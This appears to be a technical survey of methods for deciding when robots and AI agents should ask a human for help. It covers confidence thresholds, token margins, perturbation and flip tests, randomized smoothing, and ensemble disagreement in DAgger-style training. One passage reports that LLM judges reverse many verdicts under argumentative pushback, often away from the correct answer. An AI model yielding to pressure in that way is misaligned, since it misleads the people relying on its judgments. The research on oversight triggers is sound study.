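An agent that learns by copying a person may have no rewards and therefore no values to compare. Chernova and Veloso built Confidence-Based Autonomy for this case. The agent collects examples of states and the actions a teacher took in them, and trains a classifier to predict the teacher's action. Each time it finishes an action, it senses its new state and runs two tests:

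1. It measures the distance from the current state to the most similar training example, which must be below a distance threshold.
2. It asks the classifier for an action and a confidence, which must be above a confidence threshold.

If the state passes both tests, the agent carries out the classifier's action. Otherwise, the agent pauses and asks the teacher for a demonstration. It then adds the teacher's answer to its examples, retrains the classifier and recalculates both thresholds.

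The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a training example and its nearest neighbour. Suppose the training examples form a ring with a radius of 10 units, and neighbouring examples are 2 units apart on average. The threshold is then 6 units. At the centre of the ring, the nearest example is 10 units away, so the agent asks for help no matter how confident its classifier is.

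Earlier systems used a single confidence threshold that an engineer picked by hand. Chernova and Veloso show that a single threshold can work poorly when some pairs of actions are easier to separate than others. In one of their examples, the classifier separated two actions perfectly, yet a fixed threshold marked 28% of the points as uncertain. In another, the threshold suited one action but marked 42% of the other action's points as uncertain. Where examples of two actions overlapped, a fixed threshold could also let the agent act in states where it was likely to be wrong.

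To fix this, they calculated a separate threshold for each decision boundary. The agent holds back some of its examples, classifies them, and sets the threshold at each boundary to the average confidence of its mistakes there. If the mistakes at one boundary had confidences of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80, the threshold would be 0.65. If there were no mistakes, the threshold would be zero and the agent would act freely. Calculating thresholds automatically also works for classifiers that measure confidence on different scales. On one dataset, the thresholds were 0.012 or less for one type of classifier and as high as 335 for another.

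If the threshold is the average confidence of the agent's known mistakes, some of those mistakes will lie above it. In the example, the agent would act without asking in a state like the one it misclassified with a confidence of 0.80. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that a few noisy examples would not dominate the threshold, and they suggest the maximum for designers who want more caution.

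The test used a simulated motorway. The agent drove at a fixed 60 miles an hour among cars doing 20 to 40, and at each step it could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It knew its lane and, with some noise, the distance to the nearest car in each of the three driving lanes. All versions began with the same 300 demonstrations, which count towards the totals below. The collision rate is the share of time steps the trained agent spent touching another car. Driving straight down the middle lane gave a rate of 30%.

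| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher guessed what the agent needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asked, separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Agent asked, separate thresholds, and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes only | 547 | 0% |

Separate thresholds halved the number of demonstrations and the collision rate compared with the best of several fixed thresholds that Chernova and Veloso had tried. Letting the agent request demonstrations where it was uncertain also worked better than letting the teacher choose them. One of the two researchers was the only teacher, so other teachers might have produced different totals.

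The remaining collisions matter more for handovers. Both agents that relied on their own requests eventually stopped asking, and both still hit other cars, typically by merging too close and clipping a bumper. In these cases the agent's confidence was above the threshold and its memory held similar examples, so neither test triggered a request. A stricter threshold might have caught some of these mistakes, though it would have led to more requests, and the agent had no way to detect that its threshold was too loose. The teacher removed the collisions by watching the agent drive and showing it what it should have done a moment earlier.

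With requests and corrections combined, the agent asked for 83% of the demonstrations, mostly in the first few minutes, but corrections made up 73% of the last hundred. The requests helped prevent accidents during training. The agent that learned from corrections alone had 278 collisions on the way to its perfect score, compared with 188 for the combined method. The combined method needed 156 more demonstrations, about 1.7 for each collision it avoided, which is a worthwhile trade for a real car.

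Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, report a similar weakness in a system that used entropy to decide when to consult an adviser. If the learned policy was confident in a wrong action, the entropy rule made the problem worse. They also tried a threshold on the top probability, which they note can fail when an action's bad effects appear only several steps later.

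### Robots that act in tokens

Many current robot policies use a design taken from language models. They divide the range of each continuous movement into small intervals and represent each interval with a token, the unit that language models process. One action may need seven tokens, three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The policy has a probability distribution for each token, so such an action has seven margins instead of one.

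Valle and colleagues combine the margins by averaging. If an action has $N$ tokens, and $p_{n,1}$ and $p_{n,2}$ are the two highest probabilities for token $n$, their uncertainty score is

$$u = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_{n,1}-p_{n,2}\right).$$

Averaging the margin across tokens can hide a near-tie in the one token that matters. Suppose a robot arm is holding a glass, and the six tokens for position and orientation each have a margin of 0.90. The gripper token has a margin of 0.02, so the policy is almost evenly split between holding on and letting go. The average margin is still 0.77, which looks safe. A harmless near-tie can also lower the average, as when the policy is split between moving 10 and 11 millimetres and either movement would do.

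Valle and colleagues applied the score to three models doing four simulated tasks. Engineers rated 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality, based on faults such as hesitation, drops and collisions. The table gives the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and poor quality. A positive number means runs with larger margins tended to be better. OpenVLA succeeded too rarely at the last two tasks to give a meaningful result.

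| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Move it near another | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Put it inside another | – | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Stack it on another | – | −0.57 | 0.34 |

For SpatialVLA, the margin was useful on every task. For π0, it was useful on two tasks, useless on one and misleading on the stacking task, where better runs tended to have smaller margins. The top probability showed much the same pattern, including the reversal on stacking. Measures of how jerkily the commands changed from step to step were more dependable, with moderate to strong correlations in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

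Failures were harder to pick out. When SpatialVLA picked up objects, high-quality runs had a higher uncertainty score than failed runs in only 12% of pairings, so the score separated them well. Low-quality successes scored higher than failures in 46% of pairings, close to the 50% expected by chance. In π0's stacking runs, even the high-quality ones scored higher than failures in 79% of pairings, so a trigger based on the margin would have interrupted high-quality runs more readily than failed ones. All these figures use averages over whole runs, so they show only whether the margin can rank finished runs, which is easier than choosing when to call for help.

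Karli and colleagues studied when a robot arm in a toy kitchen should ask for help. An expert reviewed every step of 160 runs and marked a step as needing help if the robot's chosen movement did not advance the task. One trigger averaged the uncertainty scores of the tokens in each step and used a threshold meant to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. With entropy as the score, it caught 82% of those steps, but only 32% of its requests were necessary. A small network that read the token scores in order caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary.

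The network's inputs were entropy, the probability of the chosen token and two measures based on raw scores. The margin wasn't among them, but averaging it would also discard the order of the tokens. The improvement required someone to label every step. With labels only for whole runs, the network identified just 19% of the steps that needed help.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) includes a simpler way to use the history, a running average of the token probabilities. This smooths out a single uncertain step, but it may also delay the response to a sudden problem.

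Some recent systems also separate choosing an action from recognising the situation, as Chernova and Veloso did. In *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), a policy proposes several movements and chooses the one predicted to deviate least from what a human demonstrator would do. A separate monitor compares the policy's internal representation of the scene with those from normal runs, giving more weight to changes in directions where normal runs vary little. If the difference is too large, the robot can pause. Lyu and colleagues separate the two because the proposed movements can all look plausible in a situation the policy has never learned to handle.

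### Gaps over generated text

Language-model agents act by writing, and a written action has no ready-made list of alternatives. Under *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for contact between agents and people, an agent asks for help when the probability of its next action falls below a threshold. When two actions have about the same probability, the agent sends a clarification request with the options as buttons. In the paper's example, an agent repairing an online checkout service finds two configuration files, `deployment.yaml` and `deployment-canary.yaml`, and can't tell which is active. Its confidence in editing either is below the threshold of 0.8, so it asks an engineer, who clicks the button for `deployment.yaml`.

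Liang and colleagues do not say how the agent should calculate those probabilities, and the file names show why this is difficult. Suppose the command to edit the file has 21 tokens. Twenty are almost certain, with margins of 0.99. At the other token, the model must continue the file name with either ".yaml" or "-canary", which have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, a margin of 0.04. The average margin is still 0.94, so a trigger based on the average would let the agent go ahead.

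Comparing complete actions is better. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If everything after the fork is nearly certain, the two commands have probabilities close to 0.52 and 0.48, and the near-tie reappears. However, different texts can describe the same action. If a model gives "delete the file" and "remove the file" similar probabilities, the margin is small even though both lead to the same action. The agent should add up the probabilities of texts with the same effect before it compares actions, which requires a way to recognise them.

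Multiple choice avoids much of this trouble. The agent labels each candidate action with a letter, and the model answers with a letter. The model's probabilities for the letters give one number per action, which is enough to calculate the top probability, the margin and the entropy. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies this format to robots. The system predicts the outcome of each candidate movement, describes it in words, and has a model that handles both images and text choose the description that best fits the task.

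The margin only compares the options on the list. If the robot's policy can't do the task at all, every option may be bad, even one with a wide margin over the rest. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* therefore lets the system request retraining of the policy, as well as act or ask the user.

Liang and colleagues add a trigger that doesn't depend on confidence. In their worked example, once the engineer had chosen a file, the agent patched it and prepared to restart the live service. There was no rival option, but the protocol listed a restart as a critical action, so the agent had to stop and wait for approval. This example is their only evidence, and it includes no measured error or request rates.

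## Testing whether a small change flips the choice

A trigger can use the distance to the decision boundary as well as the gap between the two best options. An engineer can estimate that distance by calculation or test whether a small change flips the choice.

### Estimating the distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate the distance by treating the scores as straight lines near the current situation. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the scores of two options in situation $x$, the distance to the boundary between them is roughly

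$$d \approx \frac{|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f_1(x)-\nabla f_2(x)\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the gap between the scores divided by the size of the gap's gradient, which is how fast the gap changes when the situation moves in the steepest direction.

Suppose the delivery robot measures only the distance to the nearest car, and crossing scores 0.2 higher than waiting at two different kerbs. At the first kerb, this lead changes by 0.1 per metre, so the boundary is 2 metres away. At the second, it changes by 2 per metre, so the boundary is 0.1 metres away. If the range sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, they would reverse the second choice about 37% of the time and almost never reverse the first.

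When there are several measurements, the engineer has to put them on a common scale, because metres and metres per second can't be added. Dividing each by its typical error works well. If a typical error changes the lead by 0.03 for distance and 0.10 for speed, the gradient is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.10^2}$, or 0.104 per typical error. With a lead of 0.2, the boundary is then 1.9 typical errors away, and noise would flip the choice about 3% of the time.

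The formula is fast but can be badly wrong where the scores curve. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so they are a bad choice of score. The steep policy described earlier gave an action a probability of 0.98 only 20 centimetres from the boundary. The formula gives a distance of 1.2 metres when applied to that policy's probabilities, but the correct 20 centimetres when applied to its log-odds.

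### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the calculation with a vote. Their system makes many copies of an input, adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and classifies each one. If one option wins clearly, the system returns it, and otherwise it abstains.

A statistical test checks whether the win is clear by comparing the top two vote counts with what a fair coin would produce. The designer sets the acceptable chance, $\alpha$, of returning an option that would not have won with unlimited copies. With 100 copies, two options and $\alpha = 0.001$, the winner needs at least 67 votes. With 1,000 copies, about 55% of the vote is enough.

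Abstention therefore depends on the number of copies as well as on closeness. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A case with a 60–40 split would go to a person with 100 copies but not with 1,000 or 10,000, although it is equally close each time. A designer who wants people to see close cases would probably do better to set a fixed threshold for the vote share, such as 70%, and use enough copies to estimate each case's share.

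The vote also comes with a guarantee. If the winner's true share is at least $p_A$ and no other option's share exceeds $p_B$, the winner stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose the robot adds noise of 0.5 metres to the car's distance, and crossing wins at least 90% of the vote against waiting. The certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64 metres. If crossing won only 60%, the radius would be 0.13 metres.

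The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Changing the input moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the winner loses votes fastest if the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the movement. Even then, the winner keeps more than half the vote until the cloud has moved by $R$. The guarantee therefore holds for any classifier and every direction of change, but it covers only the winner of the vote, not the agent's original, unsmoothed choice.

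Certifying a large radius takes many copies because the system must estimate the winner's true share from a sample. If all 100 copies agree, the system can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the winner's share is at least 93%, which limits the radius to $1.5\sigma$. Certifying $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 copies. On ImageNet, a 100-copy vote took 0.15 seconds, which would be fast enough for a robot at a kerb, but a 100,000-copy certificate took 110 seconds, which would be too slow.

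### Networks with an "abstain" output

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, avoid repeated runs by building the test into the network. They calculate an upper limit $K_i$ on how fast each option's raw score can change anywhere, then add an "abstain" output. When the network prefers option $j$, the score for abstaining is

$$y_\bot = \max_{i\neq j}\left\{y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\right\},$$

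where $\varepsilon$ is the distance the designer wants to guarantee. This is the highest score a rival could reach, relative to the preferred option, if the input changed by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction.

Suppose crossing scores 5.0, waiting scores 4.0, and neither score can change by more than 0.8 per metre. If the guaranteed distance $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 metres, abstaining scores 4.0 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 4.8, so the robot crosses. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 metres, abstaining scores 5.12, so the robot abstains. The network always abstains within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, but it may also abstain further away, because scores usually change more slowly than the limit allows.

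Those limits are far too high to be useful in ordinary networks, so Leino and colleagues train the network with the extra output. Abstaining always counts as a mistake in training, which discourages needlessly steep scores. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the trained network certified all 10,000 test images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

This lowered the network's accuracy to 77.0%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Only 58.4% of the images were both correctly classified and certified, so the network would have abstained on 18.6% of the images despite classifying them correctly. If each abstention meant a handover, people would spend much of their time confirming correct choices.

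### Which changes should count

Both methods treat all changes of the same size alike, but some changes should flip the choice and others shouldn't. When a traffic light turns red, the robot should switch from crossing to waiting. But it should do the same thing whether a customer writes "please deliver it to number 9" or "please leave it at number 9".

A flip is a warning sign if the right action has not changed, or if the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Moving a car 30 centimetres closer may make crossing unsafe, so a flip there may be correct. But if the robot's sensor can't detect the difference, a flip means the robot can't determine which side of the boundary it is on. A second measurement or an operator with a better view could help. If rewording an instruction flips the choice, the problem is in how the agent reads instructions, and a person could fix it by reading the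 message. A flip between passing a post on the left and on the right needs no help.

For language models, finding changes that preserve meaning is difficult. A common method has another model paraphrase the question, then checks whether the answers vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out that the paraphrasing model may settle an ambiguity before anyone measures it. If a house has two side doors and the paraphrasing model turns "leave it at the side door" into "leave it at the door beside the garage", the delivery agent will answer consistently and the test won't detect the ambiguity.

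Their alternative is to make small edits by fixed rules, such as swapping a word for a common synonym, expanding "who's" to "who is", or putting "Hey so" in front of the question. They tested whether the spread of answers could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over four datasets, the rule-based edits scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on three groups of models, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 for the best method that only resampled answers to the original question. A trigger built on these edits would still miss many ambiguous requests and interrupt many clear ones.

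*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, repeats the request, adds a random string of characters, or swaps the order of two arguments. It avoids paraphrases because a small change of wording can matter a great deal when a model is applying a written policy. Its changes are safer than paraphrases, but they don't test whether the model would understand the same request in other words.

### Reordering the options

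Reordering is easiest to study in models that act as judges, choosing the better of two responses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen judges on 1,850 pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders. The main subject was JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each option without generating text. The other language models had to state their probabilities in their answers.

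Reversing the order within each pair changed JEV's verdict on 3.7% of pairs in a set of ordinary comparisons, and on 11.1% in a harder set that included mathematics, coding and logic. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 1.5% and 0.9%.

A flip test adds useful information to a confidence score only if some flips happen at high confidence. JEV's verdict flipped on 46% of the pairs where its confidence was below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 where it was 0.9 or more. All 23 of GPT-6 Astra's flips came at a confidence below 0.9. But 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's flips came at a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, as did more than half of those by two other models in the table below. The table also gives the AUROC for how well confidence separated wrong verdicts from right ones, before and after Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders.

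| Judge | Share of flips at confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 3% | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70% | 0.692 | 0.833 |

For JEV, a threshold of 0.9 would already have caught 92 of the 95 flips, and the second run did not help identify errors. The second run helped a lot for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. An engineer can check which case applies by running a few hundred past decisions in both orders and counting the flips above the planned threshold.

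Results on other tasks also favour testing a model over asking how confident it is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 2,000 questions about tables. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at most 0.57, while methods that varied the input or compared repeated answers reached about 0.74 to 0.75. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), repeated sampling alone detected errors on school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.783, and adding a score from small changes to the input raised it to 0.821. The two tests therefore detect partly different errors.

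Rewording a request can also change the confidence score, so that a trigger fires for one version but not for another. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial shifts in scores, even in methods with formal statistical guarantees, and proposes combining the scores from several paraphrases.

### Repeated runs and rewording

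Repeating a request is the simplest test, but it can miss sensitivity to wording. JEV gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests in one check, but changed 4 of 48 verdicts when Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, found a more extreme case in committees of five language-model agents. Each committee discussed a policy problem for 20 rounds and recommended one of three options. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with every source of randomness removed, so exact reruns were identical. The researchers used 20 versions of each of 12 problems (the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes) and checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. The final recommendation often changed between versions, and a test that only reran the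 same version would have missed this instability.

Discussion was part of the reason the committee's decisions were sensitive to wording. When the same agents judged the problem independently, their decisions were often less sensitive. In separate tests on commercial models, showing agents fewer earlier arguments also reduced the drift. A flip test on one agent's opening opinion may therefore badly underestimate how fragile the committee's decision is.

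Commercial models add randomness that users can't switch off. Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial services with identical prompts and a temperature of 0, the setting meant to make answers repeatable, but the discussions still diverged. In one problem, the fitted growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew by about half between rounds 3 and 20 when all the agents used the same model, and about fivefold when they used different ones. If an agent built on a commercial model changes its decision after a rewording, the engineer needs to run the original wording repeatedly to know whether the rewording caused the change.

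### The cost of extra runs

Repeating a test with two options in reverse order doubles the number of runs, which may be practical. But testing 20 wordings on a committee of five over 20 rounds takes 2,000 model responses for a single decision. *Second Guess* (2026) notes that repeated sampling takes too much computation for many small models running on phones and other local devices.

Testing only uncertain decisions saves time. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this idea to a robot policy, creating more altered camera images when the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is higher and then combining the resulting actions. However, testing only uncertain decisions skips the confident ones, where a flip test is most useful. Testing Qwen3.5's verdicts only when its confidence was below 0.9 would have missed 70% of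 the flips.

It may be better to choose which decisions to test by how much is at stake. The delivery robot could test every decision to cross a road and none about which side of a post to pass. Its engineers could also test a random sample of confident decisions to find out how often a small change flips them.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A flip test can't detect a mistake that stays the same after the change. On the harder set of comparisons, JEV was right in both orders on 74.0% of pairs and changed its verdict on 11.1%, leaving 14.9% wrong in both orders. Its error rate in a single order was 21.4%, so about 70% of its errors remained when the order was reversed. A trigger based on flips alone would not have handed those cases to a human.

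Combining stability with other evidence helps only if the other evidence can override it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a rule for language models that averages three scores between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers, similarity of the answers after a paraphrase, and the share of the answer's content words that also appear in a supplied source. The model abstains if the average is below 0.45. Suppose it gives the same invented answer every time and has no source. Its scores are 1, 1 and 0, which average about 0.67, so it answers. A designer could prevent this by requiring a minimum source score.

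A model that keeps its verdict under trivial changes may still reverse it when someone argues against it. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, using mostly difficult cases. Repeats, random strings and reordering changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pushback. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) found that two older OpenAI models gave consistent verdicts when asked again neutrally, but reversed 49% of them when a follow-up message argued for the other response.

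Pushback is a poor test for deciding when to hand over control, however, since a new argument may be a good reason to change a verdict. Pushback may also make verdicts less accurate. Where *Jagged Judges* had correct labels to compare with, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pushback were away from the right answer. The study also looked for a cheap way to predict which verdicts would change. The size of the majority among the nine models had a correlation with how often a verdict changed that averaged 0.59 in magnitude. The average was 0.42 for one model's consistency over repeated runs and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments swapped places.

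## Disagreement among several trained policies

Robot designers also train several policies for one task and treat the spread of the proposed actions, called ensemble disagreement, as a reason to ask a person. The method suits policies that output only a number, such as a steering angle, without probabilities or a list of alternatives to compare.

### How an ensemble produces a score

The policies need to differ, so each one gets its own version of the training data. To train five policies on 1,000 demonstrated steps, an engineer draws 1,000 steps at random for each policy, putting every step back before the next draw. Each policy learns from about 63% of the original steps, some of them repeated. A common situation appears in all five training sets, but one demonstrated only once appears in about three, so the policies may well propose different actions there.

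*ThriftyDAgger* calculates the variance of each component of the action across the policies and then averages over the components. With $K$ policies and $d$ components, the score is

$$D=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(a_{k,j}-\bar a_j\right)^2,$$

where $a_{k,j}$ is component $j$ of the action that policy $k$ proposes and $\bar a_j$ is the average over the policies. Suppose steering is the only component and five policies propose 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees. The average is 10, the squared differences are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the disagreement is 0.4.

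Averaging the variances can hide a problem in a single component, as it can with margins. Kelly and colleagues instead square the variances, add them and take the square root, so the result is never smaller than the largest variance.

Disagreement rises in unfamiliar states because training makes the policies agree only where there are examples. Suppose three policies have learned to steer a robot back to the middle of a path by turning 9.5, 10 and 10.5 degrees for each metre it has strayed. At 0.2 metres, they output 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. At 3 metres, far outside the demonstrations, they output 28.5, 30 and 31.5 degrees, a range 15 times as wide. The output of any single policy would not indicate this uncertainty.

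### From predicted differences to ensembles

Much of this work builds on DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the learner retrains on all the labeled states collected so far. The expert has to label every state, which is a lot of work for a person.

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) used a second network to reduce the labelling. Their system, SafeDAgger, uses the driving network's internal features to predict whether its steering will differ much from the expert's. It hands control to the expert when the predicted squared difference is above 0.0025. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, that is a difference of 0.05, or a fortieth of the full range.

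With this safeguard, a driving network trained only on recorded expert driving performed perfectly on the test tracks in a racing simulator. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. A version that predicted differences one second ahead, to give a person the warning they would need, showed a similar trend. But the expert was a program that knew the exact positions of other cars and could take over instantly, so the test is weak evidence about handovers to people.

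*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added ensemble disagreement. Its learner acts only if the ensemble's disagreement is below one threshold and the ensemble's average action is within another threshold of the expert's. In ordinary use, only the disagreement condition can trigger a handover, because checking the other requires the expert's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, has the expert supply an action at every step.

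Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds that let the learner act in the same share of states under each. The disagreement rule kept the learner close to its training examples. The difference rule let it act in states scattered across the whole range, including dangerous states where it matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the disagreement rule also produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training.

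Earlier work left the choice of thresholds open. Kelly and colleagues set one by recording the ensemble's disagreement each time their human driver took over, then averaging the last quarter of those records, when the learner was most like the finished policy. With 40 takeovers, the threshold would be the average disagreement at the last ten.

Kelly and colleagues then started a simulated car in states on either side of the disagreement threshold. It collided about once every 1,650 metres from low-disagreement states and once every 130 metres from high-disagreement states, where it also left the road 20 times as often. This is good evidence that disagreement tracked danger on that road, though they used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left live handovers to future work.

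### ThriftyDAgger's second score

Menda and colleagues use familiarity as a proxy for safety, but concede that this fails at bottlenecks, where even an expert must pass close to danger. *ThriftyDAgger* builds on that objection. A robot may be familiar with moving a fork towards someone's mouth because it has seen many examples, but a small error there still matters a great deal. In open space, the robot's action could differ widely from the expert's without causing harm.

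So neither how new a state is nor how much the policies' actions differ shows how precise an action must be. If the delivery robot's policies steer to points 3 centimetres apart, the disagreement is the same on a wide pavement as on a ramp with 2 centimetres to spare on each side, even though steering must be much more precise on the ramp.

*ThriftyDAgger* keeps ensemble disagreement as its novelty score and adds a network that estimates the chance of success if the robot carries on alone. The risk score is 1 minus that estimate. Training pushes the estimate towards 1 at the goal and, at every earlier step, towards the next step's estimate multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. Because of the discount, slow progress also raises the risk score. With a discount of 0.99, the success estimate is 0.90 if the robot is certain to succeed in 10 steps and 0.37 if it is certain to succeed in 100.

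The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly by choosing a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps. With that budget, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has visited. Each score gets the whole budget, so the robot can ask for help more often than the budget specifies. In simulation, novelty caused handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

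The robot must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it. It resumes only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. With a 1% budget, it gives up control at the 99th percentile of risk. The gap between the two risk thresholds, an idea taken from the earlier system LazyDAgger, stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

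In the main simulated test, robots had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the robots started from 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with a human supervisor. The table shows how often they succeeded after this training, with and without human help. The last two columns are averages over the successful runs with help.

| Handover rule | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per run | Human actions per run |
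|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| Person decides (HG-DAgger) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 9.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Novelty and risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |

In live handovers, most of the benefit seems to have come from ensemble disagreement. Adding the risk score raised successes with human help from 18 out of 20 to 20 out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance, and more than doubled the number of human actions.

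The gain in unassisted success, from 49 to 73, is more convincing. Extra teaching may explain part of it, because the full version used 43.6 human actions per successful training run, compared with 7.8 for novelty only. But the risk-only version used 35.1 and still reached only 49, so the amount of teaching can't explain the whole gain.

In the physical test, a surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight, using only camera images. Trained with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 of 15 when the person had decided when to step in during training. With help, both versions succeeded in all 15 attempts and needed 0.40 handovers per run. A robot trained only on demonstrations never succeeded.

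Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game, pausing the game whenever a robot asked for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and made 7.9 requests for help. They completed 5.1 tasks with 10.0 requests under LazyDAgger, and 3.0 tasks with 22.1 requests under SafeDAgger. Players found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 20.9 with LazyDAgger. When people instead watched all three robots and chose when to step in, without the game, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, the same as with LazyDAgger. The study didn't test a version that used novelty alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from ensemble disagreement.

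### When several actions are good

Suppose an obstacle stands in the delivery robot's path and the robot can pass safely on either side. Five policies propose −20, −20, 0, 20 and 20 degrees. The average is 0 and the disagreement is 320, 800 times the 0.4 in the earlier example. Yet four of the five policies would pass safely, two on each side.

A request for help is unnecessary here if the robot would otherwise follow one of those four policies. If it would follow their average, as Menda and colleagues' learner does, it needs help, because it would drive straight into the obstacle. Menda and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

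Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, designed a trigger for diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Such a policy learns by adding noise to demonstrated actions and practising how to undo it. The trigger reuses that exercise:

1. The policy proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The trigger adds random noise to the sequence, in many different amounts, and measures how badly the network recovers the original.
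3. It compares the average error, called the diffusion loss, with the losses on the training demonstrations.
4. The robot asks for help if the loss stays above a high percentile of those, usually the 99th, for one or two steps in a row.

The network is good at recovering actions like those it has seen in similar situations. If the demonstrations include passing both on the left and on the right, both plans have a low loss, even if they are very different.

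Lee and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms that succeeded about half the time, with 100 runs per task. The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help, and the second is the share of successful runs in which it didn't.

| Task | Diffusion loss | Ensemble disagreement | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88%, 77% | 81%, 31% | 95%, 21% |
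| Pushing, one expert | 83%, 92% | 100%, 11% | 100%, 2% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100%, 52% | 29%, 90% | 58%, 66% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68%, 82% | 22%, 27% | 26%, 31% |

The two experts in the pushing task preferred to turn the object in opposite directions, and the ensemble requested help too rarely, missing 71% of the failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' different plans created high disagreement throughout the training data, which made the trigger insensitive to failures. For example, if 5% of the training states have a disagreement of 320, a threshold at the 99th percentile will be around 320, and a failing robot with a disagreement of 100 will not request help. Having several good actions can therefore cause needless requests when the threshold is low, and missed failures when the threshold is set from the training data.

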